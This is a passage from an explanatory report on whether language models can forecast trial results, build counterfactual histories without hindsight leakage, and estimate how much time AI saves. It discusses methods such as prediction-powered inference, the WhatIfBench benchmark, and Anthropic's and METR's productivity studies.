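The researchers then trained the open models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The models' predictions became much more reasonable, with typical errors of 2.3 to 3.0 points across the five Swedish treatments. But forecasting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3 points, and using the pilot's own results as the forecast gave an error of 1.7. Chance variation among the test participants could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points. Even with nearly 5,000 test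 participants, the trial was too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.

The models trained on the pilot alone were better than the average rate at predicting which Swedish participants would get vaccinated. They relied mainly on four questions about attitudes to vaccines. But predicting who will get vaccinated is different from predicting the effect of a payment. Batistoni and colleagues scored individual predictions by their average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1. A treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes that score by only about 0.002, so a model can miss the whole effect and still look accurate.

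*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports the same problem in experiments run across several countries. Some models matched individual answers about equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they predicted effects. When the researchers chose prompts that made the simulated answers of untreated people more realistic, the errors in the predicted effects grew. Training a model to give more realistic answers may therefore not make its predicted effects more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 210 past experiments, which brought its answers 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in new studies, but its predicted effects may not have improved as well.

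### Adding predictions to a real trial

Researchers can also benefit from a model's predictions without trusting them, by combining them with human data. Suppose they have profiles of 4,000 people but can afford to run an experiment on only 1,000, chosen at random. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the model to estimate how far the 1,000 happen to differ from the rest:

**estimate = measured effect in the sample + (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the sample)**

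If the measured effect is 6 points and the model predicts 10 for everyone but 12 for the sample, the estimate is 6 + (10 − 12), or 4 points. A model that predicted 30 and 32 would give the same estimate, because an error common to both predictions cancels out. Because the sample is random, the difference in brackets averages zero over repeated samples, however bad the model is. Bad predictions therefore don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise.

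*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) applied this method to foreign-policy experiments. The model's own predictions tended to get the direction of effects right but the size wrong. Combining those predictions with a quarter of the human responses halved the typical error for individual participants, from 0.224 to 0.112.

CALM, which Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, introduced, is designed for a full trial. There the researchers know every participant's outcome, but only under the treatment that person received. CALM starts from a standard estimate of the average outcome under one treatment and adds a correction for each participant:

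**correction = (1 − D/e) × (prediction − expected prediction) × weight**

D is 1 if the participant received that treatment and 0 if not, and e is the probability of receiving it. The prediction is the model's guess at the person's outcome under that treatment. Each part of the formula does a separate job:

- In a trial that assigns people by the toss of a coin, e is 0.5, so the first factor is −1 for people who received the treatment and +1 for everyone else. Each person was equally likely to be in either group, so the corrections average zero whether or not the predictions are any good.
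- The expected prediction is the model's average prediction for people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and education. Subtracting it leaves what the model has learned from other material, such as written answers to open questions.
- The weight depends on how closely predictions track real outcomes among similar people. If they are unrelated, the weight is zero and the correction disappears.

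Suppose the model predicts an outcome 5 points higher than expected for a participant, and the weight is 0.4. The correction is −2 if that person received the treatment and +2 if they did not. Without the weight, it would be −5 or +5. If the prediction were worthless, this larger correction would make the estimate less precise than if the researchers had ignored the model. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with the right weights, CALM is at least as precise as the standard method. The weights have to be estimated from the trial's data, so the proof applies to large samples.

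These guarantees require that the assigned treatment has not influenced the predictions, but it could do so through what the model remembers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalyses a trial that made some scientific papers from 2007 free to read and counted citations. If a model remembered which papers became famous, and some did so partly because they were free, adjusting for its predictions would remove part of the effect being measured. Lowe and colleagues discuss one threat to the method's validity and report that it does not seem to be a concern in their case studies.

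In the citation trial, the predictions at best improved precision by as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. Most of the benefit across the three case studies came from turning text, such as the papers' abstracts, into numbers that a statistical model could use. The form of the question also mattered. When Lowe and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each of about 1,000 defendants would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. Asking instead which of two defendants was more likely to be arrested again produced a usable risk score.

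The gain depends on what the predictions add to the information researchers already have. If r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes after accounting for that information, a good adjustment improves precision as much as having 1/(1 − r²) times as many participants. That is about 50% more participants when r is 0.58, but only 4% more when r is 0.2.

In Sweden, using predictions from the best model Batistoni and colleagues tested was equivalent to recruiting up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. An ordinary regression on the four attitude questions did almost as well. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) likewise found that, on a technology platform, a model's predictions added little once the analysis included each user's earlier behaviour. Van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026)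 provides software to help researchers decide how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

### From surveys to policies

Survey experiments suit language models unusually well because the treatment is often just text, which the prompt can contain in full, and the outcome is an answer that someone gives shortly afterwards. The effect of a policy, by contrast, also depends on how officials carry it out and on local conditions that the prompt may not mention. In the Ghanaian trial, vaccination rates varied greatly between villages, and people's demographic profiles did not show which villages had high rates.

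Vivalt's results are the best evidence that models can forecast more than survey answers. The trials cover a broad range of economic interventions, and the wider collection of papers includes studies of school phone bans and of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. A government that has a detailed plan for a similar programme and can't wait for a trial has good reason to consult a model's forecast. The evidence is much weaker for a programme unlike any that researchers have tested.

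Even a perfect forecast of a trial's result may not give the effect of a national policy. Suppose a trial finds that job training raises employment by 5 points among those who receive it. If some of them took jobs that untrained people would otherwise have got, training everyone would raise employment by less. The trial compares trained and untrained people in the same economy, so it can't measure how training everyone would change that economy.

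Long-term estimates pose a similar problem. An estimate of how a new institution would change a country over 30 years takes 30 years to check, and even then there may be no comparable country without the institution. We can't apply a scale factor of 0.5 or 0.9 from short trials to such an estimate, because we have no evidence that the model's errors over decades are the same size or even in the same direction.

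## Alternate histories and counterfactual timelines

A counterfactual timeline sets out when events would have occurred if some earlier event, person or organisation had been absent or different. No trial can test one, so readers have to judge it by how well it is argued. Language models write such timelines fluently, but they learned from text that describes what really happened, and this can distort their estimates of what would have happened.

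### What makes a counterfactual better supported

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what a counterfactual claim means. One such claim is that if Alexander Graham Bell had died as a child, the telephone would have arrived less than a year later than it did. On Lewis's account, this is true if the telephone arrives by then in the possible worlds that are most like ours, apart from Bell's death and its consequences. A world that also lacks copper wire doesn't count, because that difference has nothing to do with Bell.

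The American inventor Elisha Gray filed a notice of a telephone design at the US Patent Office in 1876, on the same day as Bell's application. Gray's work would presumably have gone ahead without Bell, so the closest worlds without Bell include it. A short delay to the telephone is therefore plausible.

Which worlds are closest depends on what one holds fixed. Lewis discussed W. V. Quine's question of whether Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in command in the Korean War. People who have the historical facts right can give different answers. Someone who holds the weapons of the 1950s fixed will say the bomb, and someone who holds Caesar's knowledge fixed will say catapults.

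In the 1990s, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin edited a book on counterfactuals in world politics and proposed criteria for judging them. One criterion is a clear antecedent, meaning that the writer says exactly what changes. "Without Bell" could mean that Bell died as a child, gave up on the telephone in 1875 or lost the patent to Gray, and in the last case the telephone would still have arrived when it did. Another is minimal rewriting, which means changing no more of the historical record than the antecedent requires. The steps that follow should also fit known regularities, such as the tendency of rival inventors to invent the same device within a few years of each other.

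Tetlock and Belkin also asked what else would have to be true if the reasoning were sound. For example, if rivals were close behind Bell, their notebooks and patent filings should show it, and a historian can check them. Readers have little reason to believe a timeline that fails these criteria, though one that meets them all can still be wrong.

Wilkens (2026), drawing on the critic Catherine Gallagher in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, notes that reputable alternate histories of the American Civil War work from period documents and explain how diplomatic, political and economic forces would have shaped the decades after a Confederate victory. Wilkens hopes that language models can provide a new kind of evidence by generating an altered history many times to show how widely the outcomes vary. But this would measure only how much the model's stories vary.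 On Fermi questions, repeated answers from one model mostly shared the same error, so close agreement between fifty simulated histories would be weak evidence of how events would have gone.

### Artificial intelligence without Yudkowsky

An online dispute about the history of AI shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, has warned about superintelligent machines for more than twenty years. Some people blame him and like-minded thinkers for speeding up the technology they feared. One participant responded with a fictional timeline in which hardly anybody took human-level AI seriously, and a commenter thought the real difference would have been much smaller, but both were offering personal judgements.

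In the story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Researchers still invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but companies treat it as dull infrastructure and are slow to scale it up. Models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years late. Spending then rises sharply, and by 2028 the imagined world has mostly caught up with a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. So even within the story, no single number describes the delay, which is much shorter for later milestones.

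The commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI would have been six months to a year behind its actual level by 2025.

Part of the gap arises because the commenter's counterfactual differs from the story's. The commenter removed two people and anyone who would have filled the same role. The story also removes three companies and the worries of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

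The two also disagreed about how replaceable the missing people were. The commenter argued that thinking machines were already familiar from philosophy classes, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue, and that although Yudkowsky had helped connect founders with funders, many others were pursuing similar opportunities. The opposing view was that a technology can stall when nobody is excited about it, as solar power did for a couple of decades, and that Microsoft and Facebook might never have focused on language models.

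The story breaks the rule of minimal rewriting at an important point. During the pandemic, production problems and pressure from European regulators lead the Dutch company ASML to license its chip-making technology, on which it has a monopoly, to several other firms. AI chip production can then expand quickly, which helps the imagined world catch up. It is hard to see why Yudkowsky's absence would cause this. Training sets in the story also grow from trillions of tokens to quintillions within months, a millionfold increase that would require far more text than the web contains.

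The commenter's version changes less of the record, which counts in its favour, but no calculation supports the range of six months to a year. Both sides accept that capable language models would have arrived eventually. They disagree about who would have paid to train much larger ones, and when. Records of what Google, Microsoft and Facebook were planning before OpenAI published its results could help settle that. Adding more imagined detail to the story would not help, and its author conceded that none of it was evidence.

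### How WhatIfBench scores an answer

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested how well language models construct counterfactual arguments. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions adapted from sources such as the forum AlternateHistory and the *xkcd What If* site. There are 113 about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that mix the two. One question is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. The questions have no correct answers to compare with, so the benchmark scores the models' explanations.

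A language model first splits each answer into separate claims and links them in a graph. An arrow from "few people own smartphones" to "mobile internet spreads slowly" means that the answer presents the first as a cause of the second. The answer then receives two scores:

**process score = causal links the answer's text supports / all causal links in the graph**

**rubric score = total marks / (10 × number of criteria)**

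The criteria vary by question and include staying faithful to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. Each is worth 1 to 10 marks. For example, if seven of an answer's ten causal links are supported, its process score is 70%. If it also earns 32 out of 50 marks on five criteria, its rubric score is 64%. The final score is the average of the two, 67%.

GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%. Every model did worse on history and society questions, for which the table gives a separate average of the two scores. The last two columns show how often each of two faults appeared among a model's weak answers, those scoring below 60%.

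| Model | All questions | History and society | Premise drift in weak answers | Causal gaps in weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 59.7% | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 54.9% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 51.4% | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1% | 51.1% | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3% | 46.3% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0% | 48.3% | 38.6% | 66.5% |

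Premise drift occurs when an answer departs from the imagined premise, often by reverting to the real world. An answer about a world without smartphones might later describe people hailing taxis with an app. A causal gap is a missing or unsupported step, as when an answer goes from "no smartphones" to "stronger local newspapers" without explaining the connection. These rates don't show how often either fault occurs overall, because they apply only to weak answers, and the better models presumably gave fewer of those.

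Older models struggled with a far simpler form of the problem. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) gave models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and compared the probabilities they assigned to families feeding cats cabbages or fish. GPT-3 preferred cabbages, the right answer, in 71% of a large set of such items. When the next sentence began "In reality", which made fish the right answer, it preferred cabbages in 28%. The preferences of the four other models mostly changed little, which suggests that they depended more on the word "vegetarians" than on the logic of the sentence.

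### What the score omits

The process metric measures whether the answer's text supports each causal link, not whether the link would hold in the world. An implausible claim such as "because smartphones never spread, the price of bread doubled" could pass because it states a cause, an effect and a direction. A true link that the answer leaves the reader to infer should fail, because the judge is instructed to ignore outside knowledge. Some links may also fail because the program that extracts them misread the answer. Human checkers found that 8% to 11% of the extracted links in a sample were invalid.

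The rubrics test realism more directly, since some criteria require an answer to respect the constraints of its subject, such as physical laws. But Wang and colleagues designed them to accept many different outcomes. An answer that puts the delay at two years and one that puts it at twenty could both score well if fully argued.

The judge, GPT-5.4, came from the same developer as the winner, GPT-5.5, and might have favoured it, so Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5. The six models ranked in the same order, with GPT-5.5 on 65.06% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 58.90%. Bias towards a developer's own models therefore doesn't explain the result, though both judges, being language models, could still favour the same style of argument. The original judge's scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans.

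Changing the prompt affected scores more than changing the judge did. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's process score on history and society from 57% to 68%, but lowered it on science and technology from 73% to 64%. A modest gap between two models may therefore depend on the prompt.

WhatIfBench is useful for detecting badly argued alternate histories, but not for estimating how many years off a model's dates are likely to be.

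### Hindsight in estimates about the past

Someone who asks how much later an invention would have come without its inventor wants this difference:

**delay = date without the inventor − actual date**

A model usually knows the actual date of an invention from its training and, like a historian, needs it to calculate how much sooner the invention came because of its inventor. The date without the inventor is harder to estimate because almost everything the model has read about the subject comes from a world in which the inventor succeeded. For example, it may treat the rush of investment in telephones after 1877 as a sign that somebody else would soon have built one. But that investment followed Bell's success, and without him it might not have happened when it did. Using it as evidence moves the estimate closer to the real date.

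This is a form of leakage, in which the model uses later events it is supposed to leave out. Opinions can leak in too. A model that estimates AI would have been delayed by six months to a year without Yudkowsky may be repeating the commenter's guess.

Researchers can't measure how much leakage distorts estimates of such a delay, but they can measure leakage in a related task by asking a model to forecast from a past date and comparing its answers with what happened next.

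*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board study, examined what Claude Sonnet 3.5 remembered about the American economy. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for quarterly unemployment and 1.07 for economic growth, which swings more from quarter to quarter. The government publishes a first estimate of growth and revises it later, and the model mixed the two. When asked for the first estimate, it gave answers best matched by a weighted average of about two thirds the first estimate and one third the revised figure, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

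Crane and colleagues also asked the model which month's figures were the latest available for 13 economic series on each day over 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20.2% of days, more than half of its answers for at least one series named a month whose figures the government had not yet published. Some of these errors were reasonable guesses. For example, in early January 2015 the model answered that the December unemployment rate was already out, probably because it usually would have been, but the release came unusually late that month. The model named out-of-date figures more often than unpublished ones.

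In another test, Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore data from after the quarter in question. Its errors were still related to surprises in the next quarter's growth, but only after the researchers controlled for other variables, and they call this evidence preliminary. Sonnet 3.5 is also an old model. A newer one may recall the same figures more precisely, which would reduce the confusion about dates but give the model more hindsight to draw on.

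### Backdated forecasts and real ones

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's backdated inflation forecasts with those it made in real time. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, the researchers asked the model for the current month's inflation rate, which was not yet known, and for the next 12 months. In October 2025, they asked it the same questions with dates going back to 2019 and told it not to use information from after each date.

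The table compares the estimates for the current month with estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, because inflation was much harder to predict in some periods than in others.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error, relative to Cleveland's | GPT-4 Turbo wrong about rise or fall | Cleveland wrong about rise or fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated, up to the likely training cutoff of April 2023 | 2.2 times | 24% | 18% |
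| Backdated, after that cutoff | 12.8 times | 67% | 8% |
| Real forecasts | 7.3 times | 54% | 15% |

Testing the model only on the years before its cutoff would have greatly overestimated its ability to forecast. But leakage may not explain the whole difference. For those years, the training data also contains a lot about the economic conditions of the time, which a forecaster then could legitimately have used. The model lacks that background for dates after the cutoff.

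The model's inflation forecasts for May 2022 are more direct evidence of leakage. When the date in the prompt was in May 2021, 17.5% of these forecasts were exactly 8.6%, close to the actual rate of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, so 8.6% would have been a very unlikely guess without later data.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Many researchers have tried to prevent leakage by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and the rest were settled after every model's cutoff. The models were much more accurate on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 should have removed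 that advantage, but 52% of it remained.

Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the earlier questions were not simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training stopped earlier, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek.

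The instruction worked best on business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage. It removed only 33% on politics and geopolitics, probably because famous events appear so often in training text. Alternate histories are usually about famous events too, so the instruction may also work poorly for them.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it has used knowledge of later events. Sometimes the leak is obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited Turkey's and Hungary's votes to approve its membership. But about 98% of the written reasoning made no reference to later events, and the accuracy gap persisted. The three models trained to reason at length referred to later events least, yet still had the larger accuracy gap.

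In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed a test that doesn't depend on whether a model's forecast is correct. They gave a model a few economic statistics from May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asked for the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeated the prompt with the current date changed to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecast both times. They tested three open-weight models with statistics from 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and none passed. Failing does not prove that a model used knowledge it was told to ignore, because it might have reacted to the date for another reason, for example by assuming that interest rates will generally be higher in 2030.

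Leaving out the date may not hide it from the model. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports that gpt-6-luna named the exact month 81% of the time when given undated prices, policy settings and headlines from 147 months. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which hiding identifying details also failed to prevent recall.

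However, a model does not always use what it has memorized. The consumer confidence study also tested gpt-6-luna's recall of the confidence index itself, and the errors in its recall did not appear in its forecasts. Forecasts copied from memory should have contained the same errors. Researchers therefore need to test for leakage in each use, which is much harder with an alternate history.

### Models that have never seen the future

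Researchers can also try to remove the knowledge from the model. Wilkens describes work that erased most traces of Harry Potter from a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour of computing. But on a later benchmark, no existing method made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. Removing Bell would be harder still, because researchers would have to remove every later development that depended on Bell and keep the rest.

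The more thorough remedy is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In a test on share prices, predictions made with access to later text appeared significantly more profitable than those made without it. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built chat models on the same principle and described their accuracy as a conservative lower bound. That accuracy shows how much a model can predict without leakage, though a larger model might predict more.

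Other projects use much earlier cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep later text out of a historical model's training data. The model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from scanned library books. The scans contained modern catalogue entries, library stamps and web addresses, which a program had to remove. Training the model to answer questions could also introduce modern text, because developers normally use example answers written by present-day people or models.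 Luo and colleagues instead built the answers almost entirely from words in the old texts, although a modern model wrote some of the questions.

The finished model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, as it should. Other projects have had less success keeping out later information. According to Luo and colleagues, talkie can name the American president of 1936 despite its earlier cutoff.

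These models are also weak reasoners. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77%. That gap is hard to close by training on more old text, because so little of it survives in digital form.

A model trained only on text from before a certain date would allow a partial check that an ordinary model does not. Someone could describe the state of telegraph research to a model with an 1875 cutoff, then ask when a working telephone would appear, first with Bell still at work and then without him. The first question has a known answer, 1876. If the model did badly on many such questions about real inventions, there would be no reason to trust its estimate of how long Bell's absence would delay the telephone. Doing well would still leave its answers about worlds without the inventor untested,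 but at least they would not rest on hindsight.

A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 already exists. It scored 30% on science questions. It sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google", which shows that some modern text got into its training data.

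## How long would this work have taken without AI?

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out how much time AI saves. Trials are slow and usually cover one kind of task, so Anthropic and others have instead shown a language model the record of work done with AI and asked how long it would have taken without AI. That time is a counterfactual for a single case, so nobody can observe it.

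### From conversations to a growth figure

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) started from 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot. For each transcript, an automated system asked Claude to estimate how many hours a competent professional with the right knowledge, background and tools would need for the work Claude had done. It also asked how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading and checking. Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each number.

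By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The saving was about 95% for compiling information from reports, but only 20% for checking diagnostic images. Some users spent 11 minutes developing teaching materials that, by Claude's estimate, would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

Anthropic turned these savings into a figure for the whole American economy in five steps:

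1. It matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation, and took the median time estimates for each task.
2. It calculated a log gain for each task, which is the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. A cut from 84 minutes to about 17 is a fivefold speed-up and a log gain of 1.61. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations got a gain of zero.
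3. It asked Claude how many hours a week people in each occupation spend on each of their tasks. Claude's answers implied, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.
4. It weighted the log gains by these shares of time and by each occupation's share of all wages, then added them up.
5. It spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy would be using AI by the end of them.

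The fourth step is this sum:

**total gain = sum of (occupation's share of wages × task's share of working time × log gain)**

If an occupation earns 1% of all wages and spends a fifth of its time on a task with a log gain of 1.61, that gain raises national output per hour by about 0.3% over the decade (0.01 × 0.2 × 1.61).

The total was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which would double the American rate since 2019. Anthropic called this an exercise, not a prediction, because it did not account for better models or uneven adoption.

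The wages in this calculation come from official statistics, but Claude estimated how long the work takes with and without AI and how the working week is divided.

### What Anthropic checked

Anthropic reports two tests of language model estimates of how long work would have taken without AI. In the first, it reworded the question, for example by replacing "skilled professional" with "employee with appropriate skills", and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations. The logarithms of the estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 across wordings.

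This shows that Claude's estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. As with repeated answers to Fermi questions, they could all share the same error, however the question is worded.

For the second test, Anthropic took 1,000 tickets, which describe jobs to be done, from open-source software projects. The developers had estimated how long each job would take and then logged the time they spent on it. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description.

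| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concluded that Claude's estimates were only slightly less informative about direction than the developers' own. That is fair for how the estimates rank the tasks, but the gap in the last column is much wider. Squaring those correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithms of the actual times, and Claude's for about 21%. The last column is more relevant because the growth calculation adds up logarithms of times.

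The developers had a large advantage because they knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Their logged times may also have been biased towards their estimates, since a developer who has promised four hours may well record four hours.

Claude overestimated how long short tasks took and underestimated long ones, and overall it tended to guess too high. Showing it ten tickets with their actual times barely helped. Models also compress Fermi estimates towards the middle. If they do the same with conversations, the method overstates the time saved on quick jobs and understates it on long ones.

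The tickets are also a poor match for the estimates Anthropic went on to use. Claude estimated each ticket without reasoning, but it read a full transcript of each conversation and reasoned before estimating. The tickets were all about software, while the conversations also covered law, teaching and catering. Anthropic describes no similar test of its estimates of how many minutes users spent or how people divide their working week, and it lists the lack of real-world validation as a limitation of its method.

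Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings. Anthropic cites results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some work that took longer with AI. It suggests that the trials tested older models, or that users spend time correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Both explanations are plausible, but the gap would also appear if Claude's estimates of unaided time were too long.

### How much a wrong baseline matters

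If a task takes 84 minutes without AI and AI saves 80% of the time, the user spends about 17 minutes on it. If the 17 minutes is right but a professional would have needed only 42 minutes without AI, the saving falls to 60% and the log gain falls from 1.61 to 0.92.

The table repeats this calculation for other baselines. Its last column scales the growth figure in proportion, as if Claude's estimate were off by the same factor for every task.

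| True time without AI | Time saved | Log gain | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 minutes | 90% | 2.30 | 2.6 points |
| 84 minutes (Claude's estimate) | 80% | 1.61 | 1.8 points |
| 42 minutes | 60% | 0.92 | 1.0 points |
| 28 minutes | 40% | 0.51 | 0.6 points |
| 17 minutes | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the baseline always lowers the log gain by 0.69, so it reduces the estimated saving most when that saving is modest. An estimated time saving of 95% would fall only to 90%, but Anthropic's estimate of 56% for hardware problems would fall to 12%.

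Doubling the time with AI reduces the percentage saving as much as halving the time without it. If users spent another 17 minutes checking and correcting each answer outside the chat, the saving would again be 60%.

Random errors on individual tasks matter much less than a shared error because they largely cancel out when many tasks are added together. The software tickets suggest that Claude tends to overestimate, but correcting for this would require knowing the size of the error in every kind of work, not only in software.

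### The January 2026 revision

Anthropic (2026) revised the growth figure two months later, in a report on what it calls economic primitives. This time it analyzed a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from its API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. The original method gave 1.8 points for each set of data.

Critics had objected that the method assumed Claude's work was always usable, so Anthropic asked Claude whether it had succeeded at each task and multiplied each task's log gain by its success rate. The average rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. This lowered the estimate of extra growth to 1.2 percentage points a year based on Claude.ai and 1.0 based on the API.

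This correction may still overstate the gain, because it treats a failed attempt as if it took no time. Suppose the user spends 17 minutes with Claude on every 84-minute task, then has to do a third of the tasks by hand because Claude failed. The average time is 17 + 0.33 × 84, or about 45 minutes, which gives a log gain of 0.63, compared with 0.67 × 1.61, or 1.08, under the correction. If every task worked like this, growth would rise by about 0.7 points instead of 1.2. Anthropic counters that a task may consist of several smaller ones, and that workers may use AI only for those it does well.

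The success ratings are also Claude's estimates. Anthropic compared the new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and considers them right in direction but not exact.

Anthropic also tested what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. If a surveyor spends four hours a day inspecting buildings and four writing reports, and AI makes the writing five times as fast, the original method halves the log gain of 1.61, which gives an overall speed-up of 2.2. But if every report needs an inspection, the same day's work takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of only 1.7. When Anthropic assumed that tasks depend on each other in roughly this way, its estimate of extra growth fell to 0.7–0.9 points. Adjusting for failures as well reduced it to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. If workers could instead shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most,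 growth would rise by 2.2 to 2.6 points.

One choice, described in a footnote, matters more than any of these. The larger sample contained many rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide how often a task must appear to be counted. It chose a minimum of 200 conversations in a million because that reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points. The proportion is close to the minimum that privacy rules had imposed on the first sample, so there was a reason for the choice. But because Anthropic chose the minimum to match the first result, the second 1.8 for Claude.ai does not confirm the first. If Anthropic had counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the figure would have been about 5 points.

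The figure rises so much because a qualifying task counts for all the time that people in the occupation spend on it, no matter how few of them use Claude. If the average log gain were 1.61 in both cases, 1.8 points would imply that AI speeds up about 11% of American work, measured by wages, and 5 points would imply about 30%. The growth figure therefore depends heavily on how much people must use AI for a task before it counts.

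The average unaided time also rose, from 1.4 hours in November to 3.1 in January. Different ways of averaging may explain much of the increase. In November, Anthropic first took the median for each task, which reduces the influence of a few very long conversations. The two averages therefore don't show that people now give Claude longer tasks.

### METR's transcripts

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a similar study of its own staff in February 2026. Seven technical staff supplied 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful results. METR instructed GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

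METR measured how long the work took with AI instead of asking a model to estimate it. It counted each ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message, and counted it only once even if several agents were running. The measure is rough because it records one short message as ten minutes and leaves out twenty minutes spent reading code without typing.

Dividing the judge's estimate by this time gives the time savings factor. The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people, allowing for day-to-day variation.

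| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. A trial that makes developers finish one job before starting the next, as METR's own 2025 trial did, could therefore underestimate the benefit of AI.

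METR checked the judge against 34 staff estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. Four people gave estimates for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person gave estimates for another eight from the finished work alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the staff estimates, and the logarithms of the two sets correlated at 0.83.

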